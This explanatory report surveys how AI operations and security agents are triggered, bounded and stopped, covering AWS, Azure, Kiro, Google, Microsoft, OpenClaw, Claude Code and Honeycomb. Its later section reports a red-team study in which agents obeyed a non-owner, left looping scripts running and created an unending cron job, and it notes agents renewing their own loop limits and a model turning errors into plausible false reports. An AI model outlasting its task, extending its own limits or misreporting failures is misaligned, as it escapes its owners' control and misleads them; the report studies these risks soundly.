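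The documentation is more likely to be right, because it fits the billing rules. Microsoft counts any processing as active flow, including background work that nobody requested in a chat, so a model that monitored continuously would use tokens and appear in the variable part of the bill. A customer who stops the agent without deleting it still pays the 4 AAUs an hour, even though Microsoft says a stopped agent cannot monitor anything, so that fee can hardly be for monitoring. Similarly, an agent that reaches its monthly spending limit can no longer chat or act but stays in always-on flow.

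Microsoft says on its pricing page that AI responses begin "when issues are detected" and bills them as active flow, which supports the same conclusion. Microsoft could still run some background learning at its own expense, as Amazon does, without it appearing on the bill.

Some state carries over. Microsoft says the agent's "persistent memory from past interactions" makes it more efficient over time, and recommends giving it skills and documents to keep it brief and accurate.

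### The Kiro team's dispatcher

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, put an agent on its ticket queue. The team runs the servers that carry every user's request to a language model and return the answer. The servers handle models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers in several regions, and each model in each region has its own alarms.

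The design is close to the bounded-run pseudocode in the last section. When an alarm goes off, monitoring software opens a ticket. One long-running dispatcher watches the ticket queues and starts a session of Kiro's command-line program for each ticket. The session is headless, meaning it runs without a person interacting with it. It investigates, posts its evidence on the ticket, and waits for the on-call engineer to decide what to do. The team uses the same command-line program that Amazon sells to its customers, with no specially trained model or other framework, and configures it with plain text files that engineers review like code.

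Some of those files are playbooks, which Kiro calls skills. The team has 107, each for one situation. The agent starts with only an index and opens a full playbook when a ticket matches it. Somarouthu says that putting every runbook into the starting instructions stops working at about the tenth, because instructions for alarms that did not go off fill up the context. Even with the index, long investigations that end too early usually do so because the agent runs out of context. If a single ticket can use up the context, a persistent loop covering every ticket would have to condense its history constantly and would lose detail each time.

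The session can also use other models. The strongest available model leads the investigation, and cheaper, faster ones do the searches that can run in parallel. For very ambiguous judgments, the agent asks models from three companies and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

In Somarouthu's main example, an availability alarm went off for one of the models at 02:33 on a Sunday because answers to users were stalling halfway, and a ticket opened automatically. The session worked through five stages, which the team calls orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. A diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It attributed the stalls to either a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, confirmed that customers were affected, and recommended a next step. Each claim linked to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and replied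 with one sentence saying which course to take.

The agent diagnosed the problem but did not repair it, and its diagnosis left two possible explanations. Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, which must mean every hypothesis except these two. The diagnosis was still enough to act on, and giving an engineer two possible explanations is more useful than a confident guess at one. The claim that no human investigation would have started at that hour is fair if the alarm would otherwise have waited until Monday morning, but an alarm serious enough to page someone could have had an engineer at work within minutes.

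A week earlier, an alarm on another new model looked like a model-wide capacity shortage. The agent matched the errors to records of where the requests had gone, and found that 96.5% came from just two of the team's isolated groups of servers. The other groups had no errors (Somarouthu does not account for the remaining 3.5%, which may be errors the agent could not match). The agent then used read-only accounts to check whether the groups had unequal quotas, and the check exposed a hidden bug in a system the service depends on. An engineer could have done the same matching, but probably not across dozens of accounts in the middle of a weekend night.

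According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads. The team can require approval for the rest, about one call in 32.

The agent keeps much of what it learns after a session ends. When an engineer corrects it, the team stores the correction as a "lesson" and adds it to every later session. Closed tickets go into an archive that the agent searches first in new sessions. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or a change to an old one, and engineers review the draft. One incident showed that a playbook on rate limits needed a step about checking each group of servers, and the step was added that same night. A nightly job also helps tidy the collection, so even this system does some work without being prompted by a ticket.

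Lessons carry the most risk because each one reaches every later session, whether or not it is relevant. Somarouthu admits that the team's software for capturing lessons at one point accepted whatever text was pending. Ding and colleagues' warning about unexamined records applies here, where the records were wrong from the start.

Several sessions can run at once on tickets with the same cause. Amazon's product tries to prevent this by linking incidents before a second investigation begins. The Kiro team lets the sessions run but stops them from repeating each other's actions. The sessions share a record of escalations, and each can add an entry only if no other session has already written it. If ten sessions find that another team's system is at fault, that team gets one ticket. The Kiro method wastes some investigation time, but wrongly grouping alerts does less harm because every ticket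 still gets its own session.

### Agents that start other agents, and the December 2026 announcements

According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), AWS used its yearly conference in early December 2026 to introduce AWS Ops Agent as the "next evolution" of the DevOps Agent, already on general release. Ops Agent can review changes before they go live and help investigate and resolve problems, with networking and financial operations in preview. The triggers and prices above applied to the DevOps Agent in the months before this announcement.

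NeuBird, which sells an operations agent, used the same event to launch Incident Command. The product replaces the incident commander, who coordinates everyone's work during an outage, with an agent that brings people in when it needs their judgment. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview with NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, on a broadcast channel that was a paid media partner for the conference. Ramakrishnan said some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed on. One million a day is about 12 a second, and investigating each separately at Amazon's price for an eight-minute investigation would cost nearly $4 million a day. Even an always-on agent therefore needs something cheaper to group and discard alerts before a model investigates any of them.

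NeuBird's "context engine" runs between incidents, mapping in real time how the customer's services relate to each other. The agent responds to alerts, but Ramakrishnan said it can also pick up a newly published security vulnerability, find and build the patch, and help roll it out under the customer's approval rules, in "milliseconds to seconds". A large model usually needs more than a few milliseconds to produce one reply, so the lower figure can at most describe a step that ordinary software carries out.

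Another agent can also trigger an investigation. AWS lets outside agents start DevOps Agent investigations, and since June 2026 the DevOps Agent has been able to call outside agents as tools. The monitoring company New Relic has connected its own agent, Autopilot, in this way. During an investigation, New Relic's agent shares measurements of the application, and Amazon's shares information such as permission settings and the account's change history. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* describes the connection as a public preview.

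This saves engineers from copying findings between two tools, but the two agents could also hand over to each other endlessly, as in the earlier example. Neither company reports that this has happened. A customer who connects two such agents would still benefit from a limit on hand-overs, set outside both agents.

AWS also uses "long-running" for agents that appear to work from shared information on a schedule. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) reports that AWS announced Shared Kiro Crew at the event, which lets colleagues use one set of agents with the same memory, skills and schedules. One of the demonstration bots monitored a code repository for new issues.

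| System | What starts a run | What runs between incidents | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | A ticket, a webhook message, a schedule, a person or another agent; a CloudWatch alarm only through a relay that the customer sets up | The customer's monitoring tools, an unbilled learning agent, scheduled evaluations and custom agents | Recurring causes for each alarm, people's corrections, the map of the system |
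| Azure SRE Agent | An alert that matches a response plan, a schedule, another automated trigger or a person | Azure Monitor, and any background tasks, which Microsoft bills as active work | Skills, documents, memory of past interactions |
| Kiro team's triage agent | A ticket, usually from an alarm | The dispatcher, and a nightly job that tidies the playbooks | Lessons, an archive of closed tickets, playbooks, the shared record of escalations |
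| NeuBird Incident Command | Alerts and newly published vulnerabilities, by its president's account | The context engine | The map of how services relate |

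## What starts and stops agents in security operations

In 2025 Google Cloud announced an "always-on investigation agent" for security alerts. The resulting product, the Triage and Investigation agent, investigates one alert at a time, taking about a minute on average. Other security operations agents start when an employee reports an email, when a daily timer fires, or when an analyst suspects a particular intruder.

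Security work has difficulties that dealing with a filling disk does not. Most alerts are false, yet dismissing a real one can do serious harm. An attack may also leave small traces in many separate alerts, and the intruder can change tactics once the defenders react.

### Alert triage

Google's agent is part of Google Security Operations, a security information and event management (SIEM) product that collects a customer's security records and runs detection rules over them. By default, an automatic investigation starts five minutes after the alert so that late records can arrive, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. Customers can extend the wait to 20 minutes. The investigation takes 60 seconds on average and at most 20 minutes.

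The agent first reads the alert's details and stops there if it judges the risk low. Otherwise it compares files and network addresses with Google's records of known threats, looks up when the organisation first saw them, and reconstructs which program started which, all in parallel. It then plans further searches based on the results. The analyst gets a verdict of true or false positive, with a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps.

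Many alerts never get an automatic run. The agent covers a fixed list of data sources by default, and customers can narrow it, for example to particular detection rules. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* gives a quota of around ten investigations an hour for each tenant (a customer's separate installation), for example five automatic and five manual. The agent does not queue alerts over the limit, so people have to triage them by hand. At the agent's average speed, five automatic runs would take about five minutes of each hour. They would cover at most 120 alerts a day, while Google's 2025 announcement was aimed at analysts who face hundreds.

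During a free trial from April to June 2026, larger customers could have ten automatic runs an hour, according to Google Cloud's *Google Agentic SOC trial details*. Google now sells capacity in units called Security Tokens. Customers on the more expensive plans receive 10 to 60 million tokens a day at no extra charge, according to Google Cloud's *Google SecOps Agentic SOC Security Tokens pricing and billing*. When the free tokens run out, customers without paid tokens cannot start new investigations, but investigations already under way finish. Google also builds limits into each agent to stop runaway loops, and administrators can set a daily ceiling on paid tokens.

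Intruders can exploit any such limit. One who knew about the hourly quota could set off five unimportant alerts at the start of each hour, using up the automatic runs before the alert that mattered arrived. Analysts would still find that alert in their own queue, and a customer could make the trick harder by reserving the agent for the most serious rules. Intruders can also try prompt injection, which *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep instructions separate from data.

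Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent works inside Defender, the company's set of security products, and runs automatically whenever Defender creates an alert of a supported type. Microsoft lists reported emails, more than 50 kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert, though support for the cloud and identity alerts is still in preview. One of the identity alerts is for a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

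Microsoft's agent resolves an alert itself if it concludes that the alert is false, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it concludes that the threat is real. Google's agent delivers a verdict, and the customer can build an automated playbook that acts on it. In the example in Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, the playbook waits for the agent's verdict. It then takes a step such as isolating the computer for a true positive, closes the alert for a high-confidence false positive, or sends a less certain false positive to an analyst.

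The customer also chooses whether the playbook stops or skips the agent's step when the agent cannot process an alert. Skipping keeps the rest of the automation running but leaves later branches without a verdict, so the customer needs another branch that sends these alerts to a person.

Like the relay between CloudWatch and Amazon's agent, Microsoft's agent can stop without anyone noticing. Customers may run it under an ordinary user account, and if that account's authentication expires, the agent does nothing until somebody renews it. Microsoft advises setting a distant expiry date and watching the account closely. The agent also ignores alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved, so customers have to switch off any rule that would close an alert before the agent processes it.

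### Reported phishing

The Security Alert Triage Agent grew out of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which Microsoft introduced in March 2025. Microsoft announced the earlier agent's general release at its Ignite conference later that year. A run starts when an employee reports a suspicious email and Defender creates an alert. The agent therefore never examines a phishing email that every employee overlooked, and those are left to the ordinary email filters.

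Microsoft says that many reported emails are ambiguous or harmless, and that an analyst often needs more than 25 minutes to review one. According to Microsoft, the agent reads the text, opens files and links in a safe environment to see what they do, examines screenshots and searches the customer's other security records. It then closes false alarms and leaves real threats for an analyst.

An analyst who disagrees with a verdict can change it and write down why. The correction becomes a lesson only if the analyst chooses to teach it to the agent. Defender first shows how the agent interpreted the correction, and checks that it is relevant and does not conflict with earlier ones. The agent then applies the lesson to emails that match it. Somarouthu's team at Kiro, by contrast, adds every lesson to every later session. Microsoft's method limits the damage a bad lesson can do, but someone still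 has to revisit old lessons. For example, a lesson that a supplier's invoices are legitimate becomes dangerous if an intruder takes over the supplier's mailbox.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, sells an Email Investigation Agent. According to the company's *Don't Get Reeled In*, the agent combines a reported email with records from accounts and computers to find out who else received it, who clicked, whether anything ran on their machines, and whether the attacker got into an account. These answers matter more to defenders than whether the email is judged malicious, because an email that 40 people received and nobody opened is less urgent than one that a single accountant clicked.

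### When most alerts are false

Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive, of which 20 come from real attacks, and an agent judges 95% of each kind correctly. (The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

| | Agent leaves open | Agent closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| False alarm | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Analysts now read 68 alerts instead of 1,000, which takes 34 hours instead of 500 at 30 minutes each. Most of the 68 are still false alarms, and one real attack is among the 932 closed alerts. A supervisor who checked 50 of the closed alerts at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because an agent that closed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time.

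Sending uncertain verdicts to a person, as in Google's example playbook, catches some of the attacks the agent would otherwise miss, but gives people more to read. It works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, and an intruder who imitates normal behaviour well will tend to make the agent confident in a wrong verdict.

A security agent may also get only one chance to catch an attack, because an intruder whose sign-in it has dismissed may do nothing else that matches a detection rule. In operations, a disk that is still filling after a failed repair sets off its alert again, and the dispatcher gets another chance.

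Vendors mostly describe the benefit as time saved. In June 2026 Google said its agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, as reported in TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Those figures would imply a saving of about 2.5 million hours of analysts' work, but that estimate leaves out the time analysts spend checking the agent's verdicts and includes alerts that nobody would have opened.

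Customers can measure the effect on their own analysts. Chaudhary and Jagadeesh (2026), in *FinOps for SecOps*, a Google Cloud article on controlling the cost of security agents, recommend running manual work and the agent side by side for two to four weeks before relying on the agent. The test would be more informative if the analysts did not see the agent's verdicts, since people tend to agree with an answer they have seen. Chaudhary and Jagadeesh also advise having new analysts triage alerts without AI at first, so that they do not learn to approve whatever the agent concludes.

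### Attacks spread over many alerts

An intruder might sign in with a guessed password on Monday, add a mailbox rule on Wednesday that hides replies from the finance department, and send a false invoice on Friday. Each event may set off an alert, but each has a plausible innocent explanation, so an agent that looked at them one at a time could dismiss all three.

Defender links alerts using software separate from the triage agent. Under the basic rule Microsoft described in 2024, the software adds an alert to an existing incident if it is closely related to that incident's alerts within a certain period, and otherwise creates a new incident. The exact criteria are a trade secret, but Microsoft has named some of the clues, such as a shared attacker address, the same user or device, or a phishing email followed by a click. The software keeps comparing incidents after creating them and may merge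 them. According to Microsoft, this can reveal multistage attacks that would otherwise look like unrelated, harmless alerts.

Microsoft documented in 2024 that Defender did not merge incidents with closed ones or reopen resolved ones. This makes a wrong verdict more harmful. If the agent dismisses Monday's sign-in and its incident closes, Wednesday's mailbox rule starts a new incident without the sign-in. An analyst could still find the sign-in by searching the employee's history, but would have to think to look there.

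Google's triage agent also works on single alerts. It reads some information about the alert's case, including its tags and priority, and can search other records for the same account or address. Chaudhary and Jagadeesh advise against using agents to group alerts, because a SIEM does this faster and more cheaply than a language model. AWS does use a model to group alerts in its DevOps Agent, usually within a 20-minute window. That suits a fault that sets off a dozen alarms at once, but it is too short for the invoice fraud, which takes five days.

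Gao, Hammar and Li tried a different way of connecting alerts, in which the agent predicts the next ones. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built a research agent that responds to an attack already known to be under way. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the logs and guesses which tactic the attacker is using.
2. It proposes several actions and simulates where each would lead, including the alerts that should follow.
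3. It takes the action with the shortest estimated recovery time.
4. If the real alerts differ from the predicted ones, a model revises the guess about the tactic and the agent plans again.

A tactic here is a category from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The run ends when six conditions hold. The defenders must have contained the attack, worked out its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker's access, strengthened the system against a repeat, and restored service. The agent tries to minimise the total time to that point:

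J = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_τ₋₁, a_τ₋₁)

Here s is the list of six conditions at each step, a is the action, c is the number of minutes it takes, and τ is the step at which all six conditions become true.

Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with leading general-purpose models. But they tested the agent on logs of past incidents, so the attackers could not react to anything it did. The agent's simulation also lets each condition change only from false to true, so it cannot represent an intruder who is evicted and returns through a second way in.

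### Threat hunting and "continuous" detection

Threat hunting means searching for intruders who have set off no alert. It seems to need a persistent loop more than any other task, because no event starts a run and the search is never complete. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* promotes an agent that "proactively searches your environment" for attacks that bypass ordinary defences.

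Google Cloud's *Threat Hunt agent overview* describes a hunt that an analyst starts by picking one subject, such as a known criminal group, a piece of malware or a technique for stealing passwords, and a period of past records, seven days by default and 30 at most. The agent breaks the hunt into small questions, writes a search query for each, and examines the matching events. A hunt typically takes 60 to 90 minutes and ends with a case for the analyst that contains the evidence and one of three findings: substantial evidence, some evidence, or threat not found.

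During the preview, each customer can run two hunts at once and up to five a day. Further hunts wait in a queue, unlike Google's triage runs, but the delay is acceptable because hunts examine past records. At five hunts a day, a customer could check 35 threats every week, and the default seven-day period would leave no gaps in the records searched, provided that someone started every hunt. A finding of "threat not found" applies only to the chosen threat and period, and only to activity that the customer's systems recorded.

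Elsewhere, Google Cloud lists the same agent under "retroactive hunting", which is more accurate. Chaudhary and Jagadeesh recommend using open-ended hunting selectively because it is expensive, and say it can run in the background because its results are not urgent. They suggest turning useful patterns from a hunt into detection rules. The SIEM can then watch for those patterns all the time, and an agent needs to start only when a rule matches.

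Microsoft calls its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent "always on and zero-touch". The agent runs on Microsoft's side, needs no customer setup, and adds its findings to Defender as new alerts. Petri's *How Does Microsoft's New Security Copilot Agent Detect Hidden Threats?* reports that the agent uses generative AI to "continuously analyze" security records, but also describes a five-step investigation loop that starts "from signals".

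Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* (2026) is more specific about the trigger. When Defender flags an incident, the agent investigates it independently, gathering the alerts, system events, user behaviour and intelligence about known attackers. On this account, an intruder Defender had not noticed would not start the agent. It should still catch more than single-alert triage, because it begins with the whole incident and searches for hidden activity that the existing alerts missed.

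The agent works inside tens of thousands of customer networks, so it is probably investigating something at any given moment. "Always on" is a fair description of the service as a whole, even if the model is idle most of the time for any one customer. Incidents start the agent, and its new alerts could join or create an incident, so Microsoft needs a rule that stops the agent from repeatedly investigating its own findings.

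### Access policies

Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent has a task closer to maintenance. Conditional Access is the part of Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, that sets the rules for signing in, such as requiring a code from a phone as well as a password. New employees and applications arrive all the time, and some aren't covered by any rule. Microsoft's table comparing the agent with its chat assistant includes "continuous policy assessment", but the agent runs once every 24 hours, or whenever an administrator starts it by hand.

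Each run takes perhaps a few minutes. The agent looks for users, applications and AI agent accounts added in the last 24 hours, checks which policies cover them, and looks for overlapping policies to combine. It also reviews its earlier suggestions to avoid repeating them. Microsoft doesn't charge for this scan. Charges begin only if the agent finds something new and drafts a suggestion, though customers must pay for a minimum capacity either way.

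Caps limit what one run can cover:

- up to 300 users and 150 applications
- four pairs of similar policies that might be combined

The caps on each run hardly matter for a company that hires a few people a day. If that company bought a competitor and added 1,000 accounts overnight, one run could review only 300 of them. The next day's run would cover only the following 24 hours, so the other 700 might go unreviewed unless an administrator noticed. Combining policies is less urgent, though a company with 40 pairs of similar policies would need at least ten daily runs to review them all.

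Once a run has started, nobody can stop or pause it. The consequences are small because the agent can't lock people out of their accounts by itself. It creates new policies in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without enforcing it, and it can't change an existing policy until an administrator approves. The agent hands over its results as a list of suggestions, so a security gap stays open if nobody reads the suggestion about it.

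### Searching code for vulnerabilities

A code change, a schedule or a newly published vulnerability can start an agent's search for weaknesses in a company's own programs, even without an intruder or an alert. Ramakrishnan described NeuBird's agent starting a search when a new vulnerability is published.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. It covers systems such as RepoAudit, which searches whole code repositories for vulnerabilities, and PatchAgent, which repairs them. Such an agent may read the code, trace how user input moves through it, look up similar known weaknesses, and run a proof of concept, a small attack that shows a suspected weakness is real.

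An agent searching for vulnerabilities has a clearer stopping point than one triaging alerts, because it can stop once it has a working proof of concept. If every attempt fails, the code may be safe or the agent may have missed the weakness, and it could go on trying indefinitely. The developer therefore has to limit the time or money the agent spends. A completed scan goes out of date when someone changes the code or the libraries it uses.

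## Agents that wake themselves: heartbeats, recurring prompts and standing goals

A code scan goes out of date, so someone has to arrange the next one. Some developers leave part of that to the agent. Their agents wake at intervals to look for work, repeat an instruction for days, or pursue a goal that a team has set with no end date. These designs come closest to a persistent loop. The most detailed accounts describe personal assistants and coding tools, but on-call teams can now also buy an agent with standing goals.

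### The heartbeat in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal agent on one's own machine. Its gateway, an ordinary program that runs all the time, connects a language model to messaging services, files and a shell (a text interface that can run any command). The gateway also produces the heartbeat. With the default settings that OpenClaw documents, a beat goes like this:

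1. A timer comes due every 30 minutes, or every hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models.
2. The gateway checks whether to skip the beat. It does so if the agent is busy, if the owner has set active hours and it is outside them, or if the agent's checklist, a file called HEARTBEAT.md, exists but is empty.
3. Otherwise the gateway sends the model a fixed prompt, which instructs it to follow the checklist strictly and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. The model also receives the history of the agent's main conversation.
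4. The model works through the checklist for at most ten minutes, using tools where it needs them.
5. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word. The gateway removes the code word and discards the reply if 300 characters or fewer remain. It treats any other reply as a message for the owner.

The model therefore decides in most beats that there is nothing to do, but the gateway can skip some beats without calling the model. A checklist can give each task its own interval, such as 30 minutes for the inbox and two hours for the calendar. The gateway then includes only the tasks that are due and skips the beat if none are. If the checklist is missing, the beat goes ahead and the model decides what to do, so deleting the file causes more activity than emptying it.

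The default destination for the owner's message is "none", so the model does the work but the gateway doesn't send the result. An owner who wants warnings has to choose a channel, or they will pay for 48 heartbeats a day without receiving any messages.

Most of the tokens in a heartbeat go to rereading the conversation. OpenClaw estimates that a beat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 beats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens with the full history and at most 240,000 with fresh sessions. The ten-minute limit on each beat means the model can work on heartbeats for no more than eight hours a day.

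On most of the five tests, a heartbeat is a bounded run on a schedule. A timer starts it, an answer or a time limit ends it, and no model monitors anything between runs. A heartbeat differs from the strict form in what the agent can change. OpenClaw suggests that owners who want the checklist kept current can tell the agent to update it. An agent with that instruction can give itself work for every later run, and it can switch off its own heartbeat by emptying the checklist file. It cannot speed up the timer this way, because the interval is in the gateway's settings, though an agent with an unrestricted shell could presumably change those too.

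Another framework, Hermes Agent, has a similar feature. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes an instruction that fires in the current conversation whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed, whereas cron jobs, which start at fixed times, each open a fresh session. *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, part of an unofficial OpenClaw guide by digitalknk, recommends heartbeats for checks that benefit from the agent's context and cron for jobs that need exact timing. In the disk example, a heartbeat's context would include yesterday's clean-up.

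### Recurring prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /loop command that repeats an instruction. A developer might ask it to check every 20 minutes whether a new release has finished installing. Anthropic suggests using /loop to watch deployments, long builds and pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. Claude Code waits until the model is idle, then adds the instruction to the open session. If three checks come due during one long job, the model does a single check afterwards.

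A recurring task expires seven days after it is created. It runs one last time and deletes itself, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". The limit used to be shorter. *Claude Code Deep Dive* (the-gigi, 2026) includes a session recorded in March 2026 with a three-day expiry. For a forgotten loop that checks every 20 minutes, the change raised the maximum from 216 checks to 504. The limit applies only to time, so a loop that runs every minute could make 10,080 checks before it expires.

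If the developer gives no interval, Claude picks a wait of between one minute and one hour after each run and prints the reason. Claude can end the loop by cancelling the next wake-up when the task is complete. If a run neither cancels nor schedules a wake-up, the software starts one more run about 20 minutes later, and the loop ends if that run schedules nothing either. The seven-day expiry applies here too.

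The seven-day expiry limits a loop only if the model cannot renew the loop itself. Anthropic advises people who need a longer loop to cancel the task and create it again, and Claude has the tools to do both. A model told to keep checking "until the migration is finished" might sensibly do the same on the sixth day, which would restart the seven days.

A developer can also leave out the instruction, in which case Claude uses a built-in maintenance prompt. Claude continues unfinished work from the conversation, then deals with the pull request's review comments and failed tests. When nothing else is waiting, it looks for bugs or simplifies code. The search for bugs has no natural end, but Anthropic tells Claude not to start new projects, and to delete or publish something only if the conversation already authorised that work. The model presumably has to judge what the conversation authorised.

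Anthropic directs people away from /loop for work that has to be dependable. Its cloud tasks run on Anthropic's machines even when the developer's computer is off, and its examples include weekly checks of a program's libraries and overnight summaries of failed tests. Events on GitHub, a site that hosts code, can also start these tasks, according to Anthropic's guide to tasks on a developer's own machine. Even inside a session, Claude may replace the repeated prompt with a script that waits and passes on each new line of output, which Anthropic says is often faster and uses fewer tokens. The script acts as a small dispatcher, so ordinary code often does the waiting even in the product that comes closest to letting a model run its own loop.

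| Question | OpenClaw heartbeat | Claude Code /loop without an interval |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the model? | A timer, every 30 minutes by default | A person, then wake-ups that the model requests |
| What ends the work? | Each beat ends with an answer or after ten minutes; the series ends when someone switches it off or the checklist is empty | The model cancels it or stops rescheduling, a person stops it, or seven days pass |
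| What survives the end? | The main conversation, the checklist and memory files | The session's conversation |
| Who keeps watch in between? | Only the timer | Nobody, or a background script |
| Can the agent change its own triggers, memory or limits? | It can rewrite the checklist and its memory | It sets each wait, and could probably renew the expiry |

### Goals that a team sets once

Honeycomb, which sells software for collecting and searching telemetry, has brought standing goals to on-call work. On 3 November 2026 it introduced Personal Agents and Team Agents, which work toward goals that teams define and act "only within set limits" (Honeycomb, 2026). On 1 December it announced the general release of Personal Agents and Goal Agents. The Goal Agents appear to be the Team Agents under a new name.

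What would end such a goal depends on what kind of goal it is. Honeycomb's *Goals Are SLOs for an Agentic World* (2026) likens goals to service level objectives, or SLOs, which are targets for how well a service should work. A shop might want 99.9% of checkouts to succeed over any 30 days. In the notation used earlier, that is

□(successful checkouts ÷ all checkouts, over the last 30 days ≥ 0.999)

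Meeting this target in November does not complete it. If Honeycomb's goals resemble SLOs in this way, they are maintenance goals, which end only when the team changes or withdraws them. The "set limits" seem to be rules about what the agent may touch rather than a limit on how long it may work. Such rules would keep an agent out of the payment database, for example, but would not end its task.

Ordinary software can monitor a standing goal such as a service-level objective (SLO), because checking it takes only simple arithmetic. With 10 million checkouts in 30 days, a target of 99.9% allows 10,000 failures. A program can count the failures and start an agent when, say, a quarter of the allowance is used up in one day. The program serves as the monitor that Thangarajah and colleagues describe, and the agent handles each recovery in a bounded run.

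Standing goals are harder to check when no program can measure them. A team might reasonably ask an agent to keep the runbooks accurate, but a model then has to judge whether they still are, and the team pays for that judgment every time, even when nothing is wrong. Two competent engineers might also disagree about whether the goal is met, so its wording matters. Honeycomb's *Good Agents Need Good Managers* (2026), a review of its November event, lists setting good goals and extending trust gradually among the subjects discussed.

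AWS says its "frontier agents", which include the DevOps Agent, can work for hours or days. That describes the length of a task, such as the three-day database copy. An agent with a standing goal, such as keeping checkouts at 99.9%, never finishes, even if each piece of its work takes four minutes.

### Requests that left something running

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test early in 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine running around the clock, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

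The agents had heartbeats and cron jobs but rarely used them to pursue projects of their own. They usually asked a person for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Software faults may explain some of this, because scheduled tasks often failed to start until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February 2026. But Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents use the timers on their own initiative after the upgrade either.

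Ordinary requests had more lasting effects. The researchers tried four times to get agents into endless loops, all through Discord and on the instructions of someone who did not own the agents.

In the mildest attempt, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing changed. Ash applied this stopping condition sensibly. It waited about three minutes, with longer gaps between checks, then declared the files stable and stopped.

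The next request was a trap because Ash had to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md while also monitoring that file, so each check changed the file it was checking. Ash wrote two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and said the setup was complete. Both scripts looped with no stopping condition. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

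The researcher then had Ash contact another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two copies. It realized its mistake and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days. In that time they started their own project, writing a set of rules for coordinating agents, and Flux created a cron job with no end date to check for messages from Ash.

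The two scripts don't call a model. Ash's run ended normally and left ordinary processes behind, which cost almost nothing until there are hundreds of them. The cron job is more serious because it wakes the model each time it fires, so one request becomes an endless series of runs. A limit of 40 steps on Flux's run would not have prevented this, because creating a cron job takes a single step. A developer would have to restrict the tool that creates schedules or make every schedule expire, as Anthropic does with /loop.

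The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's estimate for one heartbeat with a full history, although the 60,000 may not include text that the models reread for each message. An endless loop can therefore cost too little to be noticed on a monthly bill, and a spending limit would probably not have caught this one.

These incidents show only that such behavior can happen. Shapira and colleagues made one attempt of each kind, did not measure how often agents fall into loops, and removed restrictions that a company would normally keep. An earlier incident turned out to be a false alarm, in which the owner panicked and shut Flux down over a seemingly endless exchange that a person had been prompting every few messages.

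### Silent failures in a system that runs all day

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the longest record of such a system in ordinary use. It studies a personal assistant that Wu built for himself and has run on one Mac since early March 2026. The assistant uses OpenClaw to reach him through WhatsApp and Discord, and it has about 40 scheduled jobs, including a daily digest and an analysis of his notes. It also has 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks on its rules and settings.

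Wu collected all 22 failures between 9 April and 2 June that reached production, went unnoticed for a time while all automatic indicators looked healthy, and received a full postmortem. He sorted them by how each error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from the developer's test machine | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A malformed character stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
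| The design rested on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software discarded the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner as a bare "502" error two days running |
| A model turned the error into plausible text | 4 | Error messages became a report on a crisis at another company |
| Someone left out a step, or the diagnostic tools were blind | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because its line was missing from the scheduler |

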